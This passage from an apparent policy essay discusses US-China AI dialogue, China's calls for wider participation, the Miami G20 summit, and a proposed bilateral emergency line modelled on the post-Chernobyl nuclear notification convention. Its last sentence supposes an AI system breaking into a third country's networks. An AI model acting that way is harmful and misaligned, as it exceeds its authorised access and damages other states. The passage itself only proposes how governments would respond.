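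China says it wants wider participation. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, praised the bilateral dialogue and called for the UN to have a central role, and Yuyuan Tantian called for more countries to be heard. Neither proposed adding other participants to the November session. The G20 includes members of both groupings, but the United States has cut back the agenda for the Miami summit and sees it largely as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to sources cited in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026).

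An emergency line between Washington and Beijing would be faster and easier to keep secret than one with many users, and the two governments could still warn other countries. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Sweden detected the radiation before Moscow had announced anything. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify any country that a nuclear accident might affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. The duty applies if harmful radiation could cross a border, regardless of who caused the accident or why. Washington and Beijing could write a similar rule into their channel, requiring whichever of them learned that an AI system had broken into a third country's networks to tell that country.
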